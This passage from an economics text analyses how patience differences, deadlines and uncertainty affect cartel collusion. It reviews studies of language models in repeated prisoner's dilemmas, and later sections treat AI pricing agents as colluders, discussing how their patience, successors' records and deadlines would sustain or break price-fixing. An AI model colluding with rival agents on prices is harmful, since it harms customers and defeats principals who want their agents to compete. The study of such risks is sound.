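Reopening the agreement is a bigger problem when the impatient firm has taken its profits first. Suppose firms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 agree that the impatient one gets the whole market in round one and 40% afterwards. In round two, the impatient firm asks for new talks, and they settle on Harrington's equal split. The whole plan is then worth 4.5 to the patient firm, less than the 5 it would have had from an equal split at the start. If it foresees this, it won't give up the first round. The trade survives if the patient firm can make the first offer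 in the new talks under Andersson's rules, because it would again offer the impatient firm 40%.

Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí (2020) study colluding players with different discount rates who can bargain again at every moment. Each player's weight in the agreement can change with circumstances, such as how much of an exhaustible resource is left, and the alternative to agreement in each round is the competitive outcome. If a solution exists, the players always prefer continuing to collude over returning to competition. The approach avoids promises that a later negotiation would overturn, but it rules out trades that depend on such promises.

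Members may also reopen talks after a defection, since a permanent price war hurts everyone. Reopening talks weakens the punishment and raises the minimum shares. If the firms return to their old shares after two rounds of price war, a member needs a share of at least 1/(1 + δ + δ²). The firm with a δ of 0.6 then needs 51% instead of 40%, and its partner with a δ of 0.9 needs 37% instead of 10%. They can still collude, but the impatient firm now gets more than half the market even if the patient one proposes the split.

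If the price war lasts only one round, the two minimum shares add up to 115%, so collusion is impossible. The firms can avoid this by making the defector accept a smaller share when collusion resumes. But they can't push an impatient defector far below its usual share, because it would soon undercut again.

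## Patience that changes or is hidden, and evidence from real cartels

A member's discount factor can change when interest rates move or the firm runs short of cash, and the other members may not notice. Both possibilities make collusion harder to sustain than in the earlier examples, where discount factors were constant and known.

### When patience changes

Dal Bó studies a version of the benchmark market in which all firms share one discount factor, δ, that varies randomly from round to round. The firms learn each round's δ before they set their prices.

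In a round with a low δ, the firms give less weight to a future price war, so undercutting the monopoly price may be too tempting. They can respond by agreeing on a lower price for that round. This works because the cut is limited to impatient rounds, whereas a permanently lower price doesn't help in the benchmark market.

The table shows the highest joint profit that two sellers can sustain when each round's δ takes one of two values with equal probability.

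| Possible values of δ | Joint profit when δ is low | Joint profit when δ is high | Average joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 or 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

When δ varies from round to round, two sellers can still charge the monopoly price in every round as long as the average δ and the lowest δ add up to at least 1. Once the sum falls below 1, more volatility lowers their average profit. They have to charge less in impatient rounds, and they can't make up the loss in patient rounds because they already charge the monopoly price.

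The lower profits in impatient rounds then weaken the punishment. If the sellers with a δ of 0.3 or 0.9 could expect a joint profit of 1 in every later round, they could sustain a joint profit of 0.75 in an impatient round. But some later rounds will also be impatient and bring lower profits, so a price war would cost the sellers less, and they can sustain only 0.6. For the same reason, lowering δ in the patient rounds from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces profit in the impatient ones. If the average δ falls below 0.5, two sellers can't collude at all, even in a round when δ is 0.9.

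Dal Bó cautions that these results may not hold for every pattern of change in δ. In some other models, patience lowers prices. If customers tend to stay with the seller they know, a patient firm has more reason to cut its price now to win customers who will keep buying from it later.

Dal Bó's firms become impatient together. When only one member's patience falls, its share may become too small to keep it from defecting. The three sellers with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 split the market 25%, 25% and 50%. If the middle seller's δ falls to 0.7 for good, its minimum share rises to 30% and it will defect. The most patient seller could prevent this by giving it 5% of the market. Adjustments like this can keep the group colluding until the middle seller's δ falls below 0.6, when the three minimum shares add up to more than the whole market.

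A temporary drop in patience is much less dangerous to collusion than a permanent one. Suppose a member with a δ of 0.9 needs cash this round, so it values next round's profit at only 0.5 of this round's, but expects its δ to return to 0.9 afterwards. Complying is worth s + 0.5 × s/(1 − 0.9), or 6s, so it needs about 17% of the market to keep complying. If its δ fell to 0.5 permanently, it would need 50%.

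Present bias works like a temporary drop that recurs every round. A present-biased member discounts everything after the current round by an extra factor b, so a unit of profit t rounds away is worth bδᵗ to it. Its minimum share is

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + bδ).

With a δ of 0.9 and a b of 0.5, this share is 18%, the same as for an ordinary member with a δ of 0.82. A trade over time is harder to sustain if the member doesn't foresee its own bias. In round one, it expects to be satisfied with 10% of the market from round two on, but in round two it wants 18%. If it took its profits first and agreed to keep 12% afterwards, it will defect in round two, even though it had expected to comply.

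### When members can't see each other's patience

A member whose patience has dropped could ask for a larger share instead of defecting. But a patient member could make the same request, and the others may be unable to tell the difference. In Andersson's bargaining model, a firm's share can first fall and then rise as its patience increases. A firm with a δ of 0.76 that faces a proposer with a δ of 0.9 would gain by seeming either less or more patient than it is.

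Uncertainty about a partner's patience can also lead members who understand the situation into a price war. Suppose a seller with a δ of 0.9 proposes a constant split to a partner whose δ is either 0.8 or 0.4. Offering the partner 60% satisfies either type and leaves the proposer with profits worth 4. Offering 20% leaves the proposer with 8 if the partner is patient and nothing if the partner is impatient and undercuts. If there is a one in four chance that the partner is impatient, the low offer is worth 6 on average, so the proposer makes it and risks a price war.

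In tacit collusion, the firms can't discuss a split, and each has to guess whether the other will keep its price high. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, analyses this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the players know each other's discount factors, both can cooperate when each has a discount factor δ of at least 1/3.

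If they don't, a player also risks cooperating alone in the first round. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the player thinks that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)/(2δ).

To cooperate, a player with a δ of 0.9 needs only a 6% chance that the other player is patient enough, but one with a δ of 0.4 needs a 75% chance. Two players with a δ of 0.4 will therefore fail to cooperate if each sees more than a 25% chance that the other is too impatient, even though both are patient enough.

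The doubts can also build on each other. Suppose each player believes that the other's δ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 2/3 chance that the other's δ is at least 1/3, but that is too low for a player whose own δ is below 3/7 to cooperate. The chance of finding a cooperative partner therefore falls to 4/7, which rules out players with a δ below 7/15, and so on. The process stops at 1/2, where a player needs a 1/2 chance of finding a cooperative partner and the actual chance is 1/2. Only 25% of randomly matched pairs can cooperate under these beliefs, compared with 44% when discount factors are known.

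### Waiting for the other firm to raise its price

Maor's players get only one chance to start cooperating, but firms can keep trying in Harrington and Zhao's (2012) *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*. Each firm is either patient enough to collude or myopic, and only that firm knows which. A myopic firm never charges the high price, so a firm that raises its price reveals that it is patient.

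Raising the price first can be expensive. Harrington and Zhao cite a study of gasoline stations in Quebec by Clark and Houde, which found that charging two cents more per litre for a few hours could reduce a station's sales for the day by 35% to 50%. US airlines signalled more cheaply by announcing future price increases, which they could withdraw before selling any tickets if their rivals didn't follow.

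Without such a signal, each patient firm would like the other to raise its price first. In the equilibria that Harrington and Zhao study, each patient firm therefore raises its price with some probability in every round until one of them does. That firm then keeps its price high for at least one more round so that a patient partner can match it.

In the benchmark market with two sellers, a firm that raises its price alone loses nothing, because it was earning nothing. It still has a reason to wait, since it takes the whole market for a round if the other firm raises its price first. Harrington and Zhao's equations give each patient firm, with a δ of 0.9, a 36% chance of raising its price per round. Two patient firms have a 60% chance of starting to collude in round one and a 93% chance of having started by the end of round three.

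Patient firms are less likely to end up colluding if the first to raise its price loses profit. In the prisoner's dilemma with profits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a firm that raises its price alone earns 0 instead of 1. Each round without a price increase makes each firm think the other is less likely to be patient, so they try less often. With a δ of 0.9, the probability that a patient firm raises its price approaches zero as its belief that its partner is patient falls toward 10%. The firms never stop trying completely, but they may never succeed. If each initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is patient, two patient firms have about a 1% chance of never colluding. That chance is about 20% if their initial belief is 20%.

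These numbers depend on which equilibrium the firms play. The last example has another equilibrium, in which every patient firm raises its price immediately as long as it believes there is at least a 6% chance that its partner is patient. Harrington and Zhao set this equilibrium aside because collusion often takes time to develop in real and experimental markets. Their model therefore shows how a delay can persist between firms that are both willing to collude, but it doesn't predict that a delay will occur.

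### Faking patience

In Harrington and Zhao's model, a myopic firm has no reason to imitate a patient one, so a high price proves that a firm is patient. Parilina and Tampieri add moderately patient firms, which do have a reason to imitate patient ones.

In their numerical example, two firms earn 1 each when they collude and 0 when they compete. A firm that undercuts its partner earns 1.4 in normal times and 2 in a boom, and the partner loses 0.3. Each round has a 70% chance of being normal. A firm needs a δ of at least 0.5 to resist undercutting in a boom, but only 0.36 to sustain an agreement to collude in normal times and compete in booms. A moderately patient firm with a δ of 0.45 would therefore like to collude in normal times and undercut its partner in the first boom.

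Suppose the first round is normal and only patient firms charge the high price in it. Two patient firms then recognize each other and collude in every later round, including booms. This can work if each firm initially believes there is a 3% to 39% chance that the other is patient. If the chance is higher, a moderately patient firm does better by charging the high price too. It risks losing 0.3, but its chance of finding a patient partner to exploit in the first boom is high enough to justify the risk.

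Patient firms foresee this, so a high price in a normal round no longer convinces them that the other is patient. If each firm sees at least a 63% chance that the other is patient or moderately patient, there is an equilibrium in which both kinds charge the high price in round one and then collude only in normal times. Two patient firms then miss out on collusion in booms, which make up 30% of rounds. They can therefore be worse off when they believe more strongly in each other's patience.

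Parilina and Tampieri get this result by assuming that a patient firm colludes in booms only if it is certain that its partner is patient. They describe such restrictions as discretionary, and the result depends heavily on this one. With δ = 0.9, full collusion is worth 10 to a patient firm, and colluding only in normal times is worth 7. If its partner turns out to be moderately patient, attempting full collusion is worth about 1.6. Two patient firms would therefore gain by attempting full collusion if each thought the other at least 64% likely to be patient.

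The effect is weaker when Parilina and Tampieri let the firms take longer to learn about each other. In one equilibrium, a moderately patient firm imitates a patient one in round one but reveals itself in round two. This delays full collusion between patient firms but doesn't prevent it. Parilina and Tampieri mention related work by Joel Watson, in which partners start with small joint projects to learn about each other's patience before they risk more.

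### Financial weakness in cartels and airlines

Researchers can't observe a firm's discount factor directly, so they use interest rates and financial accounts as proxies. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examine 81 international cartels that US or European authorities convicted of colluding after 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7, and provide 654 yearly observations of cartels at risk of breaking up.

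Levenstein and Suslow estimate how different factors affect the probability that a cartel still operating in a given year breaks up in that year. They separate break-up through antitrust action from what they call natural death, which includes cheating, disagreement and the entry of new competitors. They use financial ratios to measure the patience of individual firms. A firm that relies more on debt has to make fixed payments to its lenders, so it needs cash more in the short run.

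They find that changes in firm-specific discount rates, measured in this way, have a statistically significant effect on how long cartels last. They conclude that members close to bankruptcy are too impatient to keep colluding. Changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels.

This difference is plausible. If punishment takes a year to begin, doubling the interest rate from 5% to 10% raises a member's minimum share by only about four percentage points, while a firm that may not exist next year could need most of the market.

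But the evidence on interest rates is mixed. *Price Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by the same economists, covers more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. It finds that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates (rates minus inflation) were high. One possible reason for the difference is that the longer period includes the unusually high real rates of the early 1980s. High interest rates also tend to coincide with weak demand, although the study considers business cycles too.

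The financial ratios have weaknesses as a measure of patience. They are unavailable for privately held firms, and they may reflect the state of the cartel itself, because a cartel that is already failing earns its members less and so weakens their finances. Levenstein and Suslow later wrote cautiously that financial weakness "could raise individual discount rates".

It is also often unclear why a cartel ended. Almost 80% of the cartels in the international sample ended with antitrust intervention, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Levenstein and Suslow argue that a firm that reports its own cartel in exchange for leniency is also choosing to defect. They cite the French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, which confessed to a cartel in methionine, a feed additive, that no longer had much effect on prices, but kept quiet about a more successful cartel in methylglucamine, a chemical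 used in medical imaging. This is convincing for voluntary confessions, but the largest group of break-ups, 29 of the 81, came from investigations that didn't begin with a leniency application, a customer's complaint or an earlier cartel case.

Airline data show more directly which firms cut prices first. *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars* (Busse, 2002) studies 14 major US airlines from 1985 to 1992 and finds that those in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, especially if they had a lot of debt. An airline was also more likely to join an existing price war if a larger share of its traffic was on routes that the instigator served.

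The pattern fits the incentive constraint, since a firm that urgently needs cash gives less weight to the cost of a price war. But debt is an imperfect proxy for impatience here too. An airline in poor financial condition may cut fares because it has more empty seats, which are worth nothing once the plane leaves. Its owners may also take bigger risks because creditors would bear much of the loss if the airline failed. Entering bankruptcy could even lengthen a firm's horizon, because creditors who expect to become its owners have more reason to protect its future profits. A price war also doesn't prove that the airlines were colluding beforehand.

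### When patience makes a price war attractive

A financially weak member may also cause a cartel to fail without defecting. Levenstein and Suslow cite work by Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who point out that the stronger firms may prefer to drive such a member out of the market because they can't count on its cooperation and will earn more once it is gone.

*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) shows that this motive can make collusion impossible for very patient firms. In the model, a firm that earns low profits for long enough may go bankrupt and leave the market permanently. Each firm's financial strength changes randomly, and everyone can observe it. Any firm can start a price war that lasts until it or all its rivals have failed, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive.

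A simple example shows why patience matters. Suppose two sellers divide the benchmark market, and one of them is financially stronger. If the stronger seller undercuts, it earns 1 in that round. Neither earns anything for the next five rounds, after which there is a 70% chance that the weaker seller has failed and a 30% chance that the stronger one has. The survivor then has the market to itself. Undercutting is worth 1 + 0.7δ⁶/(1 − δ) to the stronger seller, so its minimum share is

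1 − δ + 0.7δ⁶.

| δ of the stronger seller | Minimum share if no one can go bankrupt | Minimum share if it has a 70% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The stronger seller will accept an equal split only if its δ is between about 0.51 and 0.92. Below that range, it undercuts for the immediate profit. Above it, it undercuts to become a monopolist, because the profit lost over five rounds is small compared with the gain from a permanent monopoly. As its δ approaches 1, the share it wants approaches its chance of winning the price war.

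If the odds never changed, the sellers could still avoid a war by giving the stronger one a larger share. At a δ of 0.95, the stronger seller needs 56% and the weaker one, with a 30% chance of winning, needs 27%. But in Wiseman's model the weaker seller may later become the stronger one and demand the larger share, so it can't credibly promise to keep accepting less. The seller that is ahead today expects to lose its advantage, so it attacks before that happens.

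Wiseman gives a general condition for this outcome. It compares an equal share of the collusive profit with a monopolist's profit multiplied by a firm's chance of winning a price war when it is at its strongest and its rivals are at their weakest. If the second amount is greater, very patient firms can't sustain collusion, and a price war begins almost immediately. In the benchmark market with two sellers, the condition holds if the chance of winning is above one half. The condition fails if the firms' products are so different that two colluding firms earn twice as much as a single monopolist, because eliminating a rival then brings no gain.

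All the firms in Wiseman's model have the same discount factor, so the one that attacks is the strongest rather than the most patient. Suppose instead that two sellers split the market equally, but one has a δ of 0.95 and the other has a δ of 0.7. If the patient seller has a 70% chance of winning, it attacks, although its impatient partner would have complied. If the impatient seller has the 70% chance, both comply, because the impatient one isn't willing to wait for the monopoly profit. A patient member therefore also needs a financial advantage to attack first. Patience and financial strength may often go together, since a firm with large cash reserves can usually borrow more cheaply.

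Whether a defeated rival stays out of the market also matters. In the US railroad cartel of the 1880s, courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business, so bankrupting a competitor didn't remove it. Wiseman finds that the possibility of new entrants may also help firms collude, because a newcomer might risk a price war against a single monopolist but not against several firms acting together.

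Wiseman's examples include the steamboat price war of 1824 to 1826 between New Jersey and Manhattan. At one point the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner, and its poorer competitor eventually collapsed. In Richmond, Virginia, Southern Bell Telephone accepted five years of heavy losses before it bought its competitor in 1903 for a third of the original asking price. Both firms were willing to give up current profits for later ones, but the cases don't show whether they were more patient than their rivals or just had more money.

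The airline evidence fits impatience better than predation, since in Busse's data the financially weaker firms were more likely to start the price wars. Levenstein and Suslow's result fits both explanations, because a cartel with a nearly bankrupt member might break up when that member needs cash now or when a patient rival sees a chance to get rid of it.

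## Deadlines, known last rounds and random endings

A member's patience can also drop to zero on a date everyone knows in advance, such as when its contract or task ends. If an agent cares only about the profits it earns before its task ends, whether it can collude depends heavily on whether anyone knows which round will be last.

If the task has a 20% chance of ending after each round, an agent's δ of 0.98 falls to 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784, and its minimum share rises from 2% to about 22%. But its δ is the same in every round, so the usual conditions for collusion apply. Four such agents can still collude in the benchmark market, where four members need an average δ of 0.75, but five can't, because they need 0.80.

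A task with a 20% chance of ending each round lasts five rounds on average. An agent that knows it has exactly five rounds is more patient than one facing that random ending for the first four rounds, when its δ is 0.98, but its δ is zero in the fifth. If all the agents have this deadline, nobody can punish a defection in round five, so they all undercut and earn nothing. Because they will earn nothing in round five whatever they do in round four, they undercut in round four too. The same argument applies to round three, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting collapse unravelling.

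Collusion also unravels when the ending is random but has a latest possible date. If the task may end after any round but can't continue past round 30, the agents have no future collusion to lose by defecting in round 30, so the unraveling starts there.

### When one member leaves

Collusion is less likely to unravel when the members don't all stop at once. The examples below are derived from the benchmark market's incentive constraints and are not published results.

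Suppose one of two members leaves for good after round T and has no successor. In round T, the departing member will undercut unless it gets the whole market. Its partner won't let it have the whole market, because the partner will have the market to itself from the next round on, whatever it does now. Both defect in round T, and collusion unravels back to the first round.

Now suppose there are three members with a δ of 0.9 and one of them leaves after round T. The group can keep the monopoly price throughout by giving the leaver the whole market in its last round:

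| Round | Leaver's share | Share of each other member | Value of the agreement to the leaver | Value to each other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before T | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 | 4.5 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| After T | – | 0.5 | – | 5 |

The leaver never gains by undercutting, because the agreement is always worth 1 to it. The other two sell nothing in round T, but they comply because undercutting would bring them 1 and lose them their future cooperation with each other, which is worth 4.5.

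The large final payment leaves the other two members no worse off than if the leaver stayed forever with a share of 0.1, since they value the agreement at 4.5 in both cases. If all three members have the same δ, they can keep the monopoly price through the departure whenever δ is at least 0.67, the same threshold as for three permanent sellers.

A known departure can even make some collusion possible. Three permanent sellers with a δ of 0.6 can't collude at all. But if one of them is about to leave, the other two have future profits from collusion to lose, because two sellers need a δ of only 0.5. The three can then sustain a joint profit of 0.75 in round T and 10% less for each round before that, which leaves only 0.26 ten rounds before T.

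When members differ in patience, it matters which one leaves. In the group with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the least patient member can leave without disruption. It gets half the market in each round before T and all of it in round T, and the two more patient members are willing to wait.

If the most patient member leaves instead, the member with a δ of 0.5 has to give up its sales in round T. At the monopoly price, it would do so only if it got the whole market in every later round, so the group has to lower its price as the departure approaches. If the remaining two use constant shares afterwards, joint profit falls to about 0.97, 0.88 and 0.80 in the last three rounds. If they let the impatient one take its profits first, joint profit falls only in the last round, by about 5%.

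### Successors and overlapping careers

Collusion between two members can also survive a departure if a successor takes the leaver's place. With a δ of 0.9, the leaver again gets 0.1 of the market per round and all of it in round T. Its partner will step aside in round T if it expects at least 11% of the market afterwards and if undercutting would cost it that income. The successor therefore has to start a price war if the partner cheated the leaver.

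The arrangement has a weak point, which is that the successor may not carry out the punishment. It lost nothing itself, and both sellers would earn more by starting afresh. If the partner expects a fresh start, it undercuts in round T and collusion unravels. A pricing agent is more likely to carry out the punishment if it starts with its predecessor's records and instructions.

Economists study such successions as repeated games between overlapping generations. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, compare them to an organisation with a fixed retirement age, where people of different ages work together. Players retire at staggered dates. Michihiro Kandori and Lones Smith each showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive in these games if the players are patient enough and work together for long enough between retirements.

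Kim and Morooka find that players of different ages can trade profits over time even if they all have the same discount factor. A young player values profits now much more than profits at the end of its career. An older partner can therefore concede profits to it now, and it can make the same concession to a younger partner later. Kim and Morooka show that these trades make more outcomes possible when players are less patient or overlap for longer.

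Their result describes which outcomes are possible, but the players would not necessarily keep to them. In the benchmark market, suppose two sellers with a δ of 0.9 each serve 20 rounds, and one of them retires every ten rounds. At the start of a career, an equal split is worth 4.4. If every seller had the whole market in the first half of its career and nothing in the second, each career would be worth 6.5. But sellers in the second half would undercut because they would have no future profits to lose.

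To prevent that, the older seller has to keep a small share until its last round, when it gets the whole market. For example, it can receive 21% in the first round of the second half of its career, 10% in each of the next eight rounds and everything in the last. Its younger partner gets the rest. This plan is worth 5.8 to a seller at the start of its career, and although no seller is permanent, none gains by defecting at any point.

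The overlap can't be too short. If one of the two sellers retired after every round, the younger one would have to wait a round to get the whole market. Waiting would be worth 0.9 to it, less than the 1 it could take immediately.

### How people treat a known last round

People cooperate more than backward induction predicts. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in AI agents, cites experiments by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker and by Matthew Embrey and colleagues, in which cooperation often collapses near the end of a game of known length. The first defection tends to come earlier as people play more games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that in prisoner's dilemma experiments of known length, about 10% to 20% of people still cooperate in the final round.

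David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a player who plans to defect at the end can still have good reason to cooperate early, because doing so maintains a reputation that the player can exploit in the last round. The unravelling argument assumes that each player is certain the other will follow it too, and a little doubt is enough to change the best choice.

For example, suppose you play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with profits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, and your partner either always defects or cooperates until you defect. If your partner is the cooperative kind, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, while defecting from the start earns 14. If your partner always defects, cooperating in the first round earns 1 less than defecting from the start. Cooperating at first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that your partner is the cooperative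 kind is at least 1 in 19. With only two rounds left, the chance has to be at least 1 in 3.

A known deadline threatens collusion mainly when members are confident that the others will reason backward from it to the first round. This helps explain why cooperation tends to break down late.

### Deadlines set by principals

A principal can choose when its agent's task ends and who knows the end date. If it hides the date even from the agent, the agent can only guess, as it would with a random ending.

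If the principal tells only its own agent which round is last, the agent has a reason to comply until that round and then undercut. As long as the agent has its minimum share, it does better by collecting that share first and taking the whole market at the end. Its partner loses the profit from the last round, and perhaps all later profit if it can't collude with the agent's replacement.

A partner that suspects a secret deadline will want a larger share. Suppose it has a δ of 0.98 and thinks there is a 20% chance in each round that the other agent is about to undercut it and leave. If it expects to earn nothing afterwards, it needs 27% of the market. It would need only 22% if the other agent were just as likely to leave but didn't know in advance when it would go, because there would be no final undercutting.

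Announcing the deadline in a group of two without a successor warns the partner, and the collusion starts to unravel. In a larger group, the announcement gives the others time to arrange a final payment.

That payment works only if the deadlines are staggered. Suppose two of four agents with a δ of 0.9 leave after the same round. Each would need the whole market in that round, so all four compete. The two leavers therefore have nothing to lose in earlier rounds, and nobody can collude until they are gone. If one of them instead leaves a round later, the group can keep the monopoly price except in the round of the first departure, when joint profit has to fall to 0.9. The second leaver accepts this because the whole market next round is worth 0.9 to it now. With a gap of two rounds, the group can keep the monopoly price throughout.

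A deadline that the principal may extend threatens collusion less than a firm one. If the agents set their prices before they learn whether the task will continue, their δ in the supposed last round is the chance of an extension times their usual δ. Two equal sellers with a usual δ of 0.98 can keep colluding if the chance of an extension is at least 51% at every deadline. If the principal can extend the task only once, the extension creates a later last round, and collusion can unravel from there.

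Principals who want their agents to compete would therefore do best to set the same firm, public deadline for all of them and replace them with successors that start without records. This works only if the agents act on the deadline, and language models differ a lot in whether they do.

### A tournament with random endings

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and simple programmed strategies. The profits were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, they told the model the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after that round and that its goal was to maximise its total score, and they asked it to explain its choice. Each tournament had five phases, and successful players gained copies from one phase to the next.

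With these profits, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5. Players who care equally about all rounds have a δ of 0.9 when the chance of ending is 10%, 0.75 when it is 25% and 0.25 when it is 75%. So mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two cases but not in the third.

The table compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The last two columns show how often each company's models mentioned how long the match might last. These two columns probably include runs with older models, in which the chance of ending was 10% or 25%.

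| Chance of ending per round | Gemini cooperates | GPT cooperates | Gemini mentions the horizon | GPT mentions the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 65% | 58% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 55% | 43% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 99% | 30% |

Gemini switched almost completely to defection when the chance of the game ending reached 75%, in line with the theory. The number of Gemini players grew from 2 to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini had no players left by the third phase. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in a tournament with a 10% chance of ending, where it cooperated 96% of the time and mentioned the horizon in every explanation the researchers sampled.

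Payne and Alloui-Cros take GPT-4o mini's 96% cooperation rate as a sign that it became more cooperative when matches were expected to be shorter. A simpler explanation is that the average match lasted only 1.3 rounds, so the model rarely had a defection to respond to. The rate mostly shows that the model opened with cooperation, and still did so when told that the match would probably end immediately.

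The explanations give some evidence that Gemini used the stated odds. In the sampled explanations from the 75% tournament, it cooperated only once after mentioning the horizon, and in that case it had wrongly calculated an expected length of four rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such mistakes show that the reasoning affects the choice. That is plausible in this case, but one mistake can't show how often the model's explanations reflect the real cause of its moves.

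The measure of horizon mentions is also weak. Two other language models classified a 10% sample of the explanations, and GPT-4o mini's 30% comes from only ten explanations. The paper gives overall rates of about 95% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI's models, but its figures for the separate conditions combine to only 70% and 58%.

The tournament's main limits are that it used small, now outdated models and ran each condition only once. The programmed strategies and the changing mix of players also influenced the cooperation rates. Matches were capped at 30 rounds, but fewer than 5% got that far even when the chance of ending was lowest. Because every match had a random ending, the tournament didn't test whether models stop cooperating before a known last round.

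### Known endings in newer models

Affonso tested 25 models, including several from early 2026, and told them that each game would last ten rounds. The table shows how often some of them cooperated, averaged over a set of games that included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
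| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 show no last-round effect. Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction. The two Gemini models completely stop cooperating in round ten. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates in any round, so its cooperation could hardly fall in the last one.

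Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, but the pattern may require less foresight. All the models in the table played only against fixed strategies, such as one that copies its opponent's previous move. Against that strategy, cooperating through round nine and defecting in round ten earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating. Defecting in round nine as well earns only 30, so extending backward induction to earlier rounds would have gained the models nothing. The test therefore doesn't show whether cooperation between two Gemini models would unravel. Affonso also ran each of these models only once per combination of game and opponent.

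*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports ten-round games between three language-model agents, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Cooperation collapsed in the final rounds, when the agents made similar uncooperative choices.

Smaller models may distinguish between types of ending without reasoning back from the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The largest behaved differently depending on whether the game's ending was random or known. But it still contributed its usual amount in the final round in all but one of the settings tested, even when the prompt identified that round. Most people contribute at least a little less in the final round.

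When models don't know which round is last, they may not change their behaviour as it approaches. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had models play a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. The prompt gave the current round but not the total, and the players could send each other messages. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. An earlier version of the paper compared this result with the prediction for a known ending. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected that comparison because the models couldn't know when to defect.

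An announced deadline can also change much more of a model's behaviour than its last move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the four games without a stated deadline and lost them all. It escalated much further in the eight games with a deadline and won six. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead in turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won.

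These were contests over territory rather than agreements to share profits. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline. Still, a colluding agent could make the same mistake as Claude if it judged a partner's reliability only from rounds in which that partner could still lose future profits by cheating.

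## What sets the patience of an AI agent

An AI pricing agent can respond to a rival much faster than a human manager, so interest rates hardly affect whether it colludes. By 2018, the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes, according to a report cited in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025). Suppose an agent reprices every minute, its rivals respond to a price cut within a minute, and its principal discounts profit at 50% a year. The agent's δ is then 0.999999 and its minimum share is about a millionth of the market, so about a million such sellers could collude in the benchmark market if nothing else made them impatient.

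A random ending barely changes this unless it is likely to come very soon. If the agent's task lasts a day on average, the chance that it ends in any given minute is 1 in 1,440, and the minimum share rises to only 0.07%.

A fast agent is impatient only if its objective gives little weight to profits more than a few minutes away, it learned in training to ignore them, or it knows its task is about to end.

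### Telling an agent how much the future counts

The simplest way to set an agent's patience is to write it into the prompt. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a donation game between language-model agents. In each round, a donor decides whether to pay 1 so that a recipient gets 5. The two never meet again, and the donor becomes a recipient in the next round. Each recipient posts a public message about the donor, so an agent that refuses to donate may get nothing from later donors.

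An agent that donates gives up 1 now and can gain 5 a round later, so donating is worthwhile only if 5δ is at least 1, or δ is at least 0.2. Above that level, everyone donating is an equilibrium, but so is everyone refusing. The table shows how often the agents donated when the prompt stated a δ of 0.1 or 0.99.

| Model | Donates at δ = 0.1 | Donates at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
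| o4-mini | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 73% |
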